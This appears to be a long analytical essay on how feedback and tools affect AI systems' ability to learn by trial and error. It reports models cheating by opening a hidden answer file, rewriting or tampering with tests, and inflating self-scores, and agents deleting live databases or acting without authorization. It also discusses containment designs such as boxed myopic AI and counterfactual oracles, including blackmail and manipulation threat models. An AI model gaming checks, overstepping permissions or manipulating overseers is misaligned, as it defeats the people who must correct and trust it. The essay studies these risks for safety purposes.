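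Yudkowsky warns that people must get the control of a dangerous AI right on the first try. *We will be around in 30 years* replies that the AI has the same problem, because it needs many experiments, and these leave traces that it must hide or risk exclusion. Sokolsky assumes that a rational system would wait until its plan was reliable. One of his commenters disagrees, since a system that expects people to change its goals may prefer a plan that will probably fail over being corrected for certain. In that case, a shortage of trials would lower an attempt's chance of success without making the system less likely to try.

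### Thinking in place of testing

Nate Soares and Yudkowsky answer the objection in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It*, but concede that fast thinkers must sometimes wait. In their example, a three-hour shopping trip includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the ride to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the trip becomes only two and a half times as fast. An assistant whose engineer tries one suggestion a day spends nearly all its time waiting, so faster thinking saves almost no time. It gains only if better thinking reduces the number of suggestions needed.

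Soares and Yudkowsky argue that a better thinker could spend less time on trial and error. It may realise that old observations already contain the answer, find a quicker test, run many rough tests in parallel, or build something that works whichever of its top ten guesses is right. That last option is a conformant plan. The short answer *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down* adds that a fast theorist could survey every route to a technology and take the one that needs the fewest experiments. Parallel tests do reduce the number of rounds, as the bandit results showed, but they need many people to run them.

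Their main historical example is Einstein. Astronomers first confirmed his general theory of relativity with new observations in 1919, but careful thinkers already had good reason to accept it because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. This shows that existing data can settle a question before anyone has worked out the answer. The example was also chosen in hindsight, from a field with few laws and centuries of observations. The laws that govern a server are well known too, but no theory can reveal that a particular server has a faulty memory chip without a report about that machine.

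Yudkowsky makes the boldest version of his claim in the story *That Alien Message*, which the blogger titotal quotes and disputes. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would consider general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He doesn't claim it would believe the theory. For an apple near the ground, Einstein's and Newton's predictions differ by about one part in a billion, far less than a webcam can show, so the frames can't be used to tell which theory is right.

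Singling out a hypothesis can still take more evidence than confirming it. Picking one of the million server configurations takes 20 bits, and going from even odds on it to a thousand to one takes only about 10 more. Someone who can use all the information in an observation may therefore need few observations, and *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down* argues that people often extract far less from an experiment than it offers. This argument is strong for a system with access to raw data, but weaker for an adviser that mostly gets the reader's summary.

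Current systems do not yet learn as efficiently as this reply assumes. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that AI systems could design learning methods that need as few examples as people do, or fewer, so a lack of data would slow progress without stopping it. But the paper predicts that when AI first matches people at AI research, it will still need much more data than a person to learn a new skill. Reed's objection to this line of argument is that efficient learning doesn't help where no relevant data exist.

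A commenter on Sokolsky's post observes that almost every software failure looks avoidable afterwards, yet nobody writes large programs without trial and error. The commenter suspects that the results of physical experiments are also foreseeable in retrospect, though sometimes only decades later. But a failure whose explanation is easy to check afterwards may have been one of thousands that were possible beforehand, and the planner would have had to guard against them all. Another comment asks how long the AI's feedback cycles are and how many bits of useful information each one provides, but neither side of the dispute gives figures.

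### Simulation

A system that can simulate the reader's situation accurately could do its trial and error in the simulation. The commenter anonymousaisafety, whose arguments Sokolsky adopts, raises two difficulties. First, nobody knows whether a computer can reproduce every physical process exactly. Second, for many problems, the time needed to find the best answer appears to grow exponentially with the problem's size, so even a computer built from all the matter in the solar system could not finish.

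More accurate approximations also take more computation. A program that simulates weather or an electrical circuit divides time into short steps, and halving the length of each step doubles the number of steps. Engineers use quick, rough simulations during design and slow, careful ones before manufacture, and the product can still fail. The commenter mentions an AI tool from the chip maker Nvidia that cut one calculation from three hours to three seconds at 94% accuracy, which is useful for daily work but does not replace the final check.

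The best replies are that these limits are real but don't matter much. One is that a planner only has to solve the problems its plan depends on, and that backups can make up for errors. If each method works 94% of the time, at least one of three independent methods works 99.98% of the time. If all three come from the same faulty model of the world, however, they may fail together, and the figure stays near 94%. Another reply is that the complexity results concern the hardest cases, whereas a designer can choose easy ones. If the strength of a chemical bond varies by 5% for reasons nobody can calculate, a design that applies 10% more energy than needed will still break it. The sceptic in that exchange answers that chemists often can't predict the outcome of even fairly simple reactions and have to go to the laboratory. A commenter who simulates materials for a living says that exact simulation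 is impossibly slow, but approximations work quite well for many purposes.

Simulation has already replaced some physical practice. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* describes a robot hand that OpenAI trained in simulation, which then solved a real Rubik's Cube, with significant caveats. The simulation only had to be good enough for the skill to transfer. Spacecraft are a harder case because their builders can't try the real conditions first. Soares and Yudkowsky cite space probes as evidence that people plan much more carefully when experiments are expensive. Adler's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review of their book, mentions the Mars Polar Lander, which seems to have crashed because its builders did not perfectly anticipate the conditions it would meet.

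Simulating people presents a different problem. Reed argues that a market produces information that doesn't exist until customers make their choices, so a system can't calculate it in advance. He compares this to his plans for a twelve-hour board game, which stop matching the game about five minutes in. Plans that depend on the way large numbers of people respond to one another are therefore among the least suited to foresight alone.

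### Advice in unskilled hands

Almost all of this dispute concerns systems that don't exist yet. The best evidence on what happens when inexperienced people carry out technical advice comes from a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models. Participants worked on five tasks over eight weeks without human guidance, and the main endpoint was completing a core sequence of three tasks.

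Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the sequence, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the task where AI seemed to help most, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further on average, and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

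Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned. It estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with a slight disadvantage, no effect or a substantial benefit. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the main endpoint.

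These results fit the view that manual skill can be a bottleneck, at least for novices. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the researchers suggest that a demonstration may convey manual technique better than text. They also think novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Such a reader can't supply the observations a contingency plan needs. The trial provides little evidence about advice to skilled people, who can recognise wrong answers and know what to ask next.

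The trial also does not show how much feedback contributed. Participants in both groups could attempt each task as often as they liked and learn from the results. Those with AI could also describe the results to the models and ask again, and 60% of them sent images. The trial varied access to AI but not how much feedback the models received. Heavier users and those who sent more images did no better on the one task with enough successes to analyse, but they had chosen for themselves how much to report.

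The study used models from mid-2025, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 available only in the later weeks, and much more capable models have been released since. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate. To isolate the effect of feedback, a trial would have to give all participants the same model and let only half of them tell it what happened.

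## How tools restore the feedback loop

A language model that uses tools still produces only text, but a program carries out some of that text without waiting for a person. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as a repeating cycle of thought, action and observation. The model writes some reasoning and then an instruction in a fixed format, such as a search query or a command. The program executes the instruction and adds the result to the text the model reads before it writes again. With such a program, the assistant in the earlier example would see the command's full output within seconds, instead of waiting a day for the engineer's "still slow".

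Not every tool restores the whole loop. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts 177,436 publicly available tools by what they let a system do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the system, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Experts at a workshop co-hosted by the US standards agency NIST also suggested sorting tools by access, including whether they can write as well as read. Both schemes concern what a system can change, but trial and error depends just as much on what a tool returns and how long each round takes.

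| Tool | What the system can do | What comes back | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, file reading | Observe | The state of the world, including the effects of advice that somebody followed | The person who acts on the advice |
| Code sandbox | Act on a copy | Error messages, test results, logs | The running time of the program |
| Browser, email or messaging account | Act on live systems and people | Changed pages, replies | The response of the live system or person |
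| Laboratory automation | Run physical trials | Measurements | The physical process and the preparation it needs |

### Reading without acting

Suppose the company lets the assistant read the server's log but not change anything. The engineer still applies each suggestion, so the assistant still gets one round a day. But after each round it now sees the whole log instead of two words, including the lines about requests waiting for a database connection. It can see whether she restarted the server. If she credits a suggestion with an improvement that the restart caused, the assistant can check the times and disagree. It also sees how the server behaves as traffic rises and falls on days when nobody tries anything.

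A read-only tool lets an advising system see the results of its advice, although a person still carries out every action. In Karnofsky's terms, the tool collects the results, so nobody has to add them to the data set D. The results are then much less sparse and filtered, though still delayed. Stein correctly describes agents without action tools as limited in their direct impact, but an organisation that relies on missing feedback for safety should not treat adding a read-only tool as harmless.

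Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, already gets feedback on its suggestions through its users. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern points out that Maps and the navigation app Waze collect location data from drivers' phones. Drivers follow the suggested routes, the traffic changes, their phones report the change, and the next suggestions take it into account. Neither app controls a car or a traffic light. Gwern assumes that Google also runs constant experiments on its users to increase usage, and concludes that Maps has in effect become an agent with a hidden goal. One can doubt that conclusion, since Google chooses the experiments, and still accept that Maps gets feedback through its drivers.

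Reading helps only if the outcome leaves a trace that the tool can reach. A patient's recovery may never appear on the web, but a system with access to the hospital's records could find it weeks later. The system must also be able to connect the trace with its own advice. A chatbot without memory usually can't, unless the connection is written in what it reads, as when the engineer notes in the configuration file that she changed a value on the assistant's suggestion.

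Reading the web also exposes the system to false feedback. The engineer misreports by accident, but some people write web pages to mislead. Stein notes that an agent with access to the open web is more likely to encounter prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a page to manipulate the AI systems that read it. No web tool is purely read-only, because every page request sends data to someone else's computer.

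### Trials on a copy

A code sandbox is an isolated environment where a system can run programs without affecting anything outside it. If the company puts a copy of its server in one, the assistant can run its 720 rounds a day there and send the engineer only the configuration that worked.

A popular example of such a loop is autoresearch, a small project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, an agent changes a script that trains a language model, runs the training for a fixed time, and checks one number that measures how well the trained model predicts new text. It keeps the change if the number improved and undoes it otherwise. With five-minute runs, that allows 12 trials an hour, or nearly a hundred in a night. The loop behind *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which searches for statistical models that are easy to interpret, is deliberately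 designed to run without people. Its instructions include the line "do NOT pause to ask the human if you should continue", and if the agent stops anyway, it automatically receives the message "Continue." A typical run has 50 to 200 iterations, which would take between seven weeks and more than six months if a person approved one iteration a day.

Read-back from a sandbox can be detailed. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists compiler error messages, which identify mistakes before the program runs, and pass or fail test results, which are the most common kind of read-back. Some systems also use a fuzzer, a program that feeds unusual inputs to the code until something breaks and then returns the input that broke it. In the chip-design experiment described earlier, such detail led to better results than a bare pass or fail.

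Agents often make little use of the feedback that tools give them. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) examined agents that fix software bugs. Even when commercial agents could run code without restriction, they changed their code after running it in only 49.2% of cases. Claude Code did so in 67.5% of cases and Codex in 31.0%. Most repairs seem to have been either right at the first attempt or wrong in a way that running the code did not help to correct. The agents also wrote their own checks, which differed from the official tests, so passing them did not reliably mean that the repair was correct.

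Sometimes a model doesn't need to run the code. *Code as Agent Harness* describes a system in which a language model works through a program line by line and predicts whether it will pass its tests, with precision and recall above 98% on a set of Python problems. Another system did about as well with a simulated tester as with a real compiler. Trials add little information when a system can already predict their results, which is more likely for a Python exercise than for a server with unfamiliar hardware and traffic.

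A sandbox also returns results only about the copy. If the real server slows down under Monday morning's traffic and the test traffic doesn't resemble it, the assistant may spend a night perfecting a configuration that fails on Monday. A sandbox can't show how the engineer will react to a suggestion either, unless it includes a simulated engineer like the simulated listeners in the persuasion research.

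The sandbox also hides failed trials from the reader. In the earlier calculation about failures that end an attempt, each failed trial went through a person who might notice something odd. With a sandbox, she sees only the suggestion that survived. Failures there do no damage, and the developer can watch them. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* counts this oversight among the advantages of tools that work through a fixed format, because developers can log every call, restrict access and stop a run automatically. Noticing something odd in the failures then depends on whether anybody examines the logs.

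### Live systems and people

An agent that can log in to the real server can see the results of its actions, including under live traffic, and an agent with a browser can do the same on any website where it has an account. With an email or messaging account, an agent can also write to people who never asked it anything and read their replies. If it uses a single mailbox, all the replies arrive in one place, so no developer has to pool the outcomes. Each round of trial and error still takes as long as people take to reply, which may be minutes or days.

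In Stein's data, action tools rose from 27% of tool downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads measure installations, not how often agents call a tool. Software development accounts for about 90% of the downloads. Stein attributes the growth in action tools to general-purpose ones, which let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, and rates most action tools as suited to medium-stakes work. Financial transactions are an exception, with high-stakes use growing fast.

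Stein cites a survey in which 68% of deployers restricted their agents, typically to at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Each round on the slow server took four steps, from changing a setting to reading the log, so ten steps would allow two full rounds before the engineer had to approve more. An unrestricted agent could run 30 rounds an hour, but two rounds is already as many as the engineer alone would allow in two days.

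A failed trial on a live system can do damage as well as supply information. Stein mentions agents that mistakenly deleted live databases or exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. In 2026, agents with live access also took actions that nobody had authorized. Live access gives the most realistic results, but its failures also do the most harm, which is a reason to run trials in a sandbox first and to keep a person between the sandbox and the live system.

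### Trials in a physical laboratory

Robots can restore the feedback loop for physical experiments too. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (February 2026) reported on a project with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that runs an automated laboratory customers operate through software. The project aimed to reduce the cost of making proteins in a mixture of extracted cell contents, without living cells. The mixture's many ingredients affect one another, so good combinations are hard to find without many experiments. Earlier researchers had used machine learning in the search.

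Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a loop that ran for six rounds. GPT-5 designed plates of small wells, with 78 different mixtures on each plate and four copies of every mixture. A program checked that the laboratory could physically carry out each design. Robots then combined the ingredients, generally left them to react for 20 hours and measured how much protein each well had produced. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next round.

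| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 worked from its training alone, with no earlier results |
| 2 | 32 | Results of round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | Additional ingredients, many of which GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | Internet access, a computer, data-analysis software, a paper on the previous best mixture and more detailed measurements; better cell extract and DNA |
| 5 | 62 | Results of round 4, with a similar approach |
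| 6 | 128 | A different method of selecting GPT-5's designs |

The best mixture produced the test protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the best published result of $698. It also yielded 27% more protein per litre. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 set the new record within three rounds of getting the computer, the browser and the relevant papers. The six rounds used 480 plates. The project as a whole tested about 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates in six months.

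The record can't be credited to the tools alone. The largest improvement came in round 4, when the laboratory's staff also supplied a better cell extract and a different DNA template, and GPT-5 received raw measurements, control results and records of handling errors in addition to the protein yields. The study had no parallel groups of designs that left out one of these changes, or left out results altogether, so it can't show how much feedback contributed. This is a common difficulty with research agents. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) notes that when a model runs inside a specialised control program, it is hard to separate the program's contribution from the model's ability.

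Some of the success also came from prior knowledge. Before GPT-5 had access to the paper on the previous record, it had proposed several ingredients that record depended on. The two companies were reporting on their own products, and they optimised the mixture for a single protein. When they tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, it produced detectable amounts of nine.

Robots made the rounds much larger, but the rounds were not very frequent. The reaction takes less than a day, yet the rounds averaged about one a month, and the last three took two months. People still had to prepare and load materials, buy the ingredients that GPT-5 suggested, fix solutions that did not dispense accurately and write the robots' instructions. OpenAI lists the need for human oversight of protocols and materials as a limitation.

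Over the same six months, an engineer who tries one suggestion a day would complete about 180 rounds, thirty times as many as the automated laboratory. But she would test only one suggestion per round, and would need almost a century to match the laboratory's 36,000 trials. When the odds stay fixed, bandit theory favours the laboratory's approach of running few rounds with thousands of trials in each. An adviser with a diligent reader can get more rounds than a system with robots, but it gets fewer trials and less precise measurements.

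### Gwern's case for agents

People add tools because tools make systems more useful. Gwern's essay makes this argument most fully, with one part about acting and one about learning.

The part about acting rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that also governs the earlier shopping trip, in which only the ride got faster. If people account for a fraction *h* of the time that a loop takes, and the rest becomes *s* times as fast, the whole loop speeds up by a factor of

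1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

When *h* is one half, this factor approaches 2 as *s* grows. Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading. If a human overseer causes half of the delay in each decision, improving the trading program can at most double the speed of its decisions, and a competitor without an overseer will beat it.

Keeping a person in the loop also slows decisions by a larger factor as the system gets faster. Suppose a system and its overseer each take an hour per decision. If the system becomes 60 times as fast, a decision takes 61 minutes instead of 120, with the overseer still taking 60. Removing the overseer would have doubled the speed at the outset, but would now make decisions 61 times as fast.

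Gwern argues that people eventually make the decisions worse too. In chess matches where players could each consult a program, they at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mainly chose among moves the program suggested. From around 2007, by his account, human mistakes increasingly decided the games, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. An overseer who rarely needs to intervene also loses the skill to do so.

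Gwern argues that a system that chooses its own data learns more from it than one with a fixed data set. Suppose a server fails at some load between 1 and 1,000 requests a second. Someone who must choose all the tests in advance needs about 1,000 of them to find the exact limit, while someone who sees each result before choosing the next test can halve the range each time and finish after ten. Gwern cites a general result for a simple problem, in which the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

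Adaptive choice matters even more when success is rare. A large collection of random robot-arm movements would contain almost no successful grips, so a system could learn little about gripping from it. A system that controls the arm can repeat its most promising movement with small variations. Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves in human games and reached superhuman strength only by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so with enough data to learn when acting helps, it should never do worse than a tool.

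A system without such feedback may also give bad advice in unusual situations. Human records mostly cover routine cases because experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a model trained only on these records has no examples of what follows from those mistakes. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* similarly argues that models trained on records can discuss a plan fluently but judge poorly whether it is feasible or how to recover if it fails. A lack of feedback can thus make a system more dangerous to a reader who trusts it, even though it also limits the system's ability to act against her.

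The argument about acting is strong evidence of commercial pressure, and the growth of action tools in Stein's data fits it. Gwern also describes how YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that learns from the later effects of its recommendations. A lead developer called it the site's biggest improvement in two years and said that it could lead users towards "a different state", whereas the old system recommended what they already knew. The recommender acts only through viewers' choices, but it still became more valuable once it learned from the consequences. Commercial pressure doesn't settle the outcome, though. Gwern cites an opposing view in Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency, and the deployers who stop their agents after ten steps evidently accept some loss of speed.

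The argument about learning supports less than it seems to. Many of Gwern's examples of useful actions happen inside the computer, such as choosing which parts of an input to concentrate on, which examples to train on or how large a network to build. A developer can let a system do all of these even if it only ever advises people. The tool in his comparison also learns from a fixed data set, whereas an adviser whose engineer reports the result of each test can search for the traffic limit in the same ten steps. The search takes ten days instead of twenty minutes, and that delay is the real disadvantage of acting only through advice here. Gwern concedes that systems that learn through action are harder to build, need more computation and sometimes need more data.

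Neither part shows that agents are safe or that restricting them is pointless. Gwern accepts that agents can do harm, and he objects to tools on the grounds that people will abandon them. He also questions how much a human check protects people, because users examine a tool's answers less as they come to trust it. But a regulator or company that can enforce a restriction on everybody removes the competition that the argument about acting relies on. Without enforcement, the lack of feedback is still a protection, but keeping it means giving up more as systems improve.

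### Gaming the measure during use

Restoring the feedback loop also lets a system get better at the wrong thing. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a measure of success, and researchers had studied it mainly in training. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) showed that it can also happen during use, with no change to the model's parameters. Suppose an agent has to increase engagement with a Twitter account. It retrieves its earlier posts, sees which did well and makes the next ones more controversial. This raises engagement but has the unintended side effect of making the posts more toxic.

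Alexander Pan and colleagues distinguish two processes. In output refinement, the model keeps revising the same kind of output, such as a post, in response to feedback. In policy refinement, it changes its way of working, for example after an error blocks its usual approach. An assistant asked to speed up a server might find that it isn't allowed to change the memory settings, and instead turn off a security check that was slowing the server down. Each cycle starts from the result of the one before, so side effects can build up. Pan and colleagues warn that testing a model once on a fixed list of questions will therefore miss the worst behaviour.

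The agent in the Twitter example needs to see the responses to its posts, because otherwise it would have no feedback to refine them with, but it doesn't need to publish them itself. If a human editor published its drafts and the system could see the engagement figures, it could still refine its posts, though more slowly, and the editor could refuse to publish any of them.

Later work measured what happens over several cycles. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Jane Pan and colleagues, 2024), one copy of GPT-3.5 rewrote 23 college application essays five times while another copy scored each draft and suggested changes. The second copy's scores rose well above those of human raters, who thought the essays got worse in the last round. A third copy, which judged each draft without having seen the earlier ones, scored them much as the humans did. The repeated exchange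 therefore inflated the scores, most of all when the writer and the judge had seen the same earlier drafts. The problem was milder with GPT-4. According to the abstract of *Honesty to Subterfuge*, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also learned to game a task by reflecting on repeated attempts, without any special training.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had newer models play ten consecutive games of the word puzzle Wordle with a memory of the earlier games. The models could find and open a hidden file containing the solution. Three of the five did so, often only after several wins and losses, and once a model had opened the file, it almost always did so again. The other two never cheated in this set-up. In single games, the models cheated more often as the puzzles got harder, and an explicit ban on hacking reduced cheating but didn't end it.

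Feedback can mislead a model even when there is nothing to exploit. In experiments for *COBALT* (2026), models received results from incorrect tests that they could not alter, and even the latest models often rewrote their code to pass those tests. An AI adviser can be misled in the same way when its reader misreports a result, though less often, because it gets fewer reports.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured both how much feedback helps models solve programming tasks and how much it leads them to cheat. It altered the tests for some tasks to contradict the written instructions, and told the models to follow the instructions. A model could then pass only by cheating, for instance by changing the tests or writing code that recognised them. Letting models submit up to ten times and learn which tests had failed raised their success on the ordinary tasks from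 80% to 83%, and their cheating on the impossible ones from 33% to 38%. On these tasks, feedback increased cheating slightly more than honest success. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and the figures are averages over models that differed widely.

Some changes to the loop reduced cheating. Letting models stop and flag a task for a person cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Making the tests read-only stopped models from tampering with them and didn't hurt performance on ordinary tasks, though some models found other ways to cheat. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks.

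Researchers who run unattended loops also rely on hidden tests to catch agents that write answers to a visible measure directly into their code. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly et al., 2026) confirmed on a new task that agents do this, as earlier benchmarks had found. The score the agents could see did not reveal the behavior, but held-out tests, whose results the agents never receive, did.

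## System designs that withhold feedback on purpose

Besides hiding test results from agents, researchers have designed whole systems around withheld feedback, for two reasons. A developer may keep results from a system so that it can't learn from them, and may also make its reward independent of results so that it has no incentive to seek or influence them.

If the engineer at the company with the slow server never tells the assistant what happened after a restart, the assistant can't use the result to correct its next suggestion. But if its training gave it a reason to want the server to fail, it still has that reason, and it may find a plan that needs no correction. Suppose she instead scores every suggestion before anybody applies it and never changes the score. The assistant can still learn from the server log the next day, but it gains nothing by causing a particular outcome because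 its score is already fixed.

The best-known designs make reward independent of results, and several of them let a good deal of outcome feedback through.

### One person in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter proposed a design called boxed myopic AI in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). They were worried about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose whatever actions earn the most reward. A very capable system might earn more by taking control of the people who issue the reward than by doing the tasks they set. Their fuller account, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), describes a session, or episode, that runs as follows.

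1. A human operator enters a room with the computer and starts the episode. The door locks, and no information can leave while it is closed.
2. The system shows a short text on a screen. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1, and the exchange repeats for a fixed number of steps.
3. If the operator wants to leave early, she presses a button. The system receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step, and only then does the door open.
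4. She leaves and may act on what she has read. The next episode begins when an operator comes back and starts it.

"Myopic" means that the system chooses its messages to maximise reward in the current episode only. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't act there until she leaves the room, and by then the episode's rewards are final. A plan that depends on outside events therefore can't raise them, and making her leave early would lower them. If the system expects a reward of 0.8 for each of ten messages, making her leave after the sixth would lower its expected total by 3.2.

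The operator still gives the system fast feedback, because she answers and scores every message on the spot. The system can use trial and error on her opinions as effectively in the sealed room as in any chat. Cohen and colleagues put her there to judge work that no program can score, such as a good argument or a promising research plan, and they say explicitly that her presence is not a safety measure. They accept that the system has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as she can tell the difference. Since the system has nothing to gain outside the room, they regard its deceptions as mistakes that people can find and fix. If a proposal turns out to be faulty, a team can ask in the next episode for the best argument against a new proposal. In another variant, two systems argue opposite sides of a question in the same room, and both lose if the door opens before the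 debate ends.

Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. The system could threaten to cause damage in the outside world unless the operator gives it high rewards. Because it is indifferent to that world, it would have no reason to call off the threat. They reply that the system can act only through the operator, so she can prevent the damage by doing nothing once she has left.

The system can learn how its proposals turn out, since an operator can return a week later and type in the result of the last one. It bases its model of the world on every earlier episode. It explores by having a human mentor choose the actions in some episodes, rather than by devising its own experiments. The probability of such an episode is proportional to the information the system expects to gain from it. Because the system starts with finite uncertainty, it can gain only a finite amount of information,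 so the mentor's share of episodes falls towards zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that the system eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, provided that the truth is among the hypotheses it starts with.

The system's beliefs about its reward are harder to control. The rewards sit in the computer's memory, where somebody could alter them later. A system that took its reward to be whatever the memory finally contains might try to trick the operator into arranging such a change after she left. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this hypothesis fits the evidence as well as the harmless one, that the reward is the value first stored. To favour the harmless hypothesis, the design penalises hypotheses that need a lot of working memory to simulate the world during an episode. Treating the outside world as frozen while the door is shut takes less working memory. If every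 accurate but harmful hypothesis needs more memory than the truth does, a heavy enough penalty brings the probability that the system eventually settles on harmless hypotheses as close to 1 as desired.

That "if" is an assumption. Cohen and colleagues support it with evidence from ten simulated control tasks, where successful neural networks tended to be wider when the task had more variables, but they call this evidence preliminary. Their guarantee also covers only what happens eventually. For the period before that, they argue informally that the system will learn that an open door ends its rewards long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. No real computer could run the system as they define it, because it has to simulate whole worlds.

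### An oracle that is scored only when nobody reads its answer

A sealed room protects the reward only because the operator can score an answer before she leaves. Many questions, such as how much profit a company will make next year, can be settled only by later events. An oracle that earns reward for accuracy then has a reason to influence those events. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a "counterfactual oracle" in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, a version of their paper on removing an oracle's motive to manipulate its users.

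On a few randomly chosen occasions, people hide the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic program waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and pays the reward. On all other occasions the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. If *F* is the quantity in question, *o* the oracle's forecast and *I* equals 1 when the answer is hidden and 0 when it is not, the reward is

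*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *S* is a proper scoring rule, meaning one that a forecaster maximises by reporting the average value it expects. The rule −(*F* − *o*)² is an example, and its best possible value is 0.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with partly self-fulfilling forecasts of a company's profit. If nobody sees the forecast, the company makes its ordinary profit. If people see it, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes 70% of the ordinary profit plus 60% of the forecast. For a company with an ordinary profit of 6, three possible forecasts have the following results.

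| Forecast | Profit if hidden | Reward if hidden | Profit if read | Reward if read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 7.8 | 0 |
| 7.8 | 6 | −3.24 | 8.88 | 0 |
| 10.5 | 6 | −20.25 | 10.5 | 0 |

An oracle scored on the answers people read would do best by forecasting 10.5, which comes exactly true when people read it. The counterfactual oracle does best by forecasting 6. If people read that forecast, it turns out to be 1.8 too low, but the oracle has already shut down and the error doesn't affect its score. In the experiment, a small neural network learned to forecast the profits of 26 such companies. Its error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on the forecasts people read did not, because it was predicting what would have happened if nobody had read them, so users have to adjust for their own reactions.

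The counterfactual oracle receives full and accurate feedback, but only on outcomes that its answer could not have affected. It also gets few rounds of feedback. If one answer in a hundred stays hidden and a user asks one question a day, the oracle receives three or four results a year, and the user goes without an answer each time. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow many questions within one hidden episode, which makes each round larger. Larger rounds help when the odds are fixed, as the bandit results showed, but help less when the world changes quickly.

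The oracle in Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) never hides its real answers. It uses a model of the world in which people always see a blank screen, works out which answer would best predict events there, and displays that answer in the real world. The drawback is that a learning system must predict how people behave in front of a blank screen, which they never see in practice. In Holtman's framework, the randomly hidden answers in the original design are a kind of exploration, so removing them removes the trials that would have supplied the data. He suggests that cases where people received an answer to an unrelated question could partly replace those trials.

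### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, does not withhold feedback. The oracle may choose only from a fixed list of answers that people have judged safe, and its reward depends on what happens after they read its choice. If it picks the one of 32 stocks that it expects to rise most, for example, its reward could fall evenly from 1 for the best performer to 0 for the worst. The protection comes from the small size of the answer, here five bits, which leaves little room for persuasion.

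People can easily exceed the limit by accident. Suppose they consider messages of up to five bits safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If they can't check the first half before they read the second, the two oracles could each supply half of a harmful message. Each answer also has to be rewarded separately, because an oracle rewarded over many questions could spread a harmful message across them.

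The list does not stop an oracle from making its answer come true. If enough investors trust the oracle, the stock it names will rise because the oracle named it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which announcing the answer doesn't change which answer is best.

### Where the incentive disappears

In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) drew these designs as diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. An ordinary forecaster on a trusted website has an arrow from its answer to the state of the world, and another from the state of the world to its reward. The forecaster can therefore raise its reward by changing the world, which gives it an incentive to do so.

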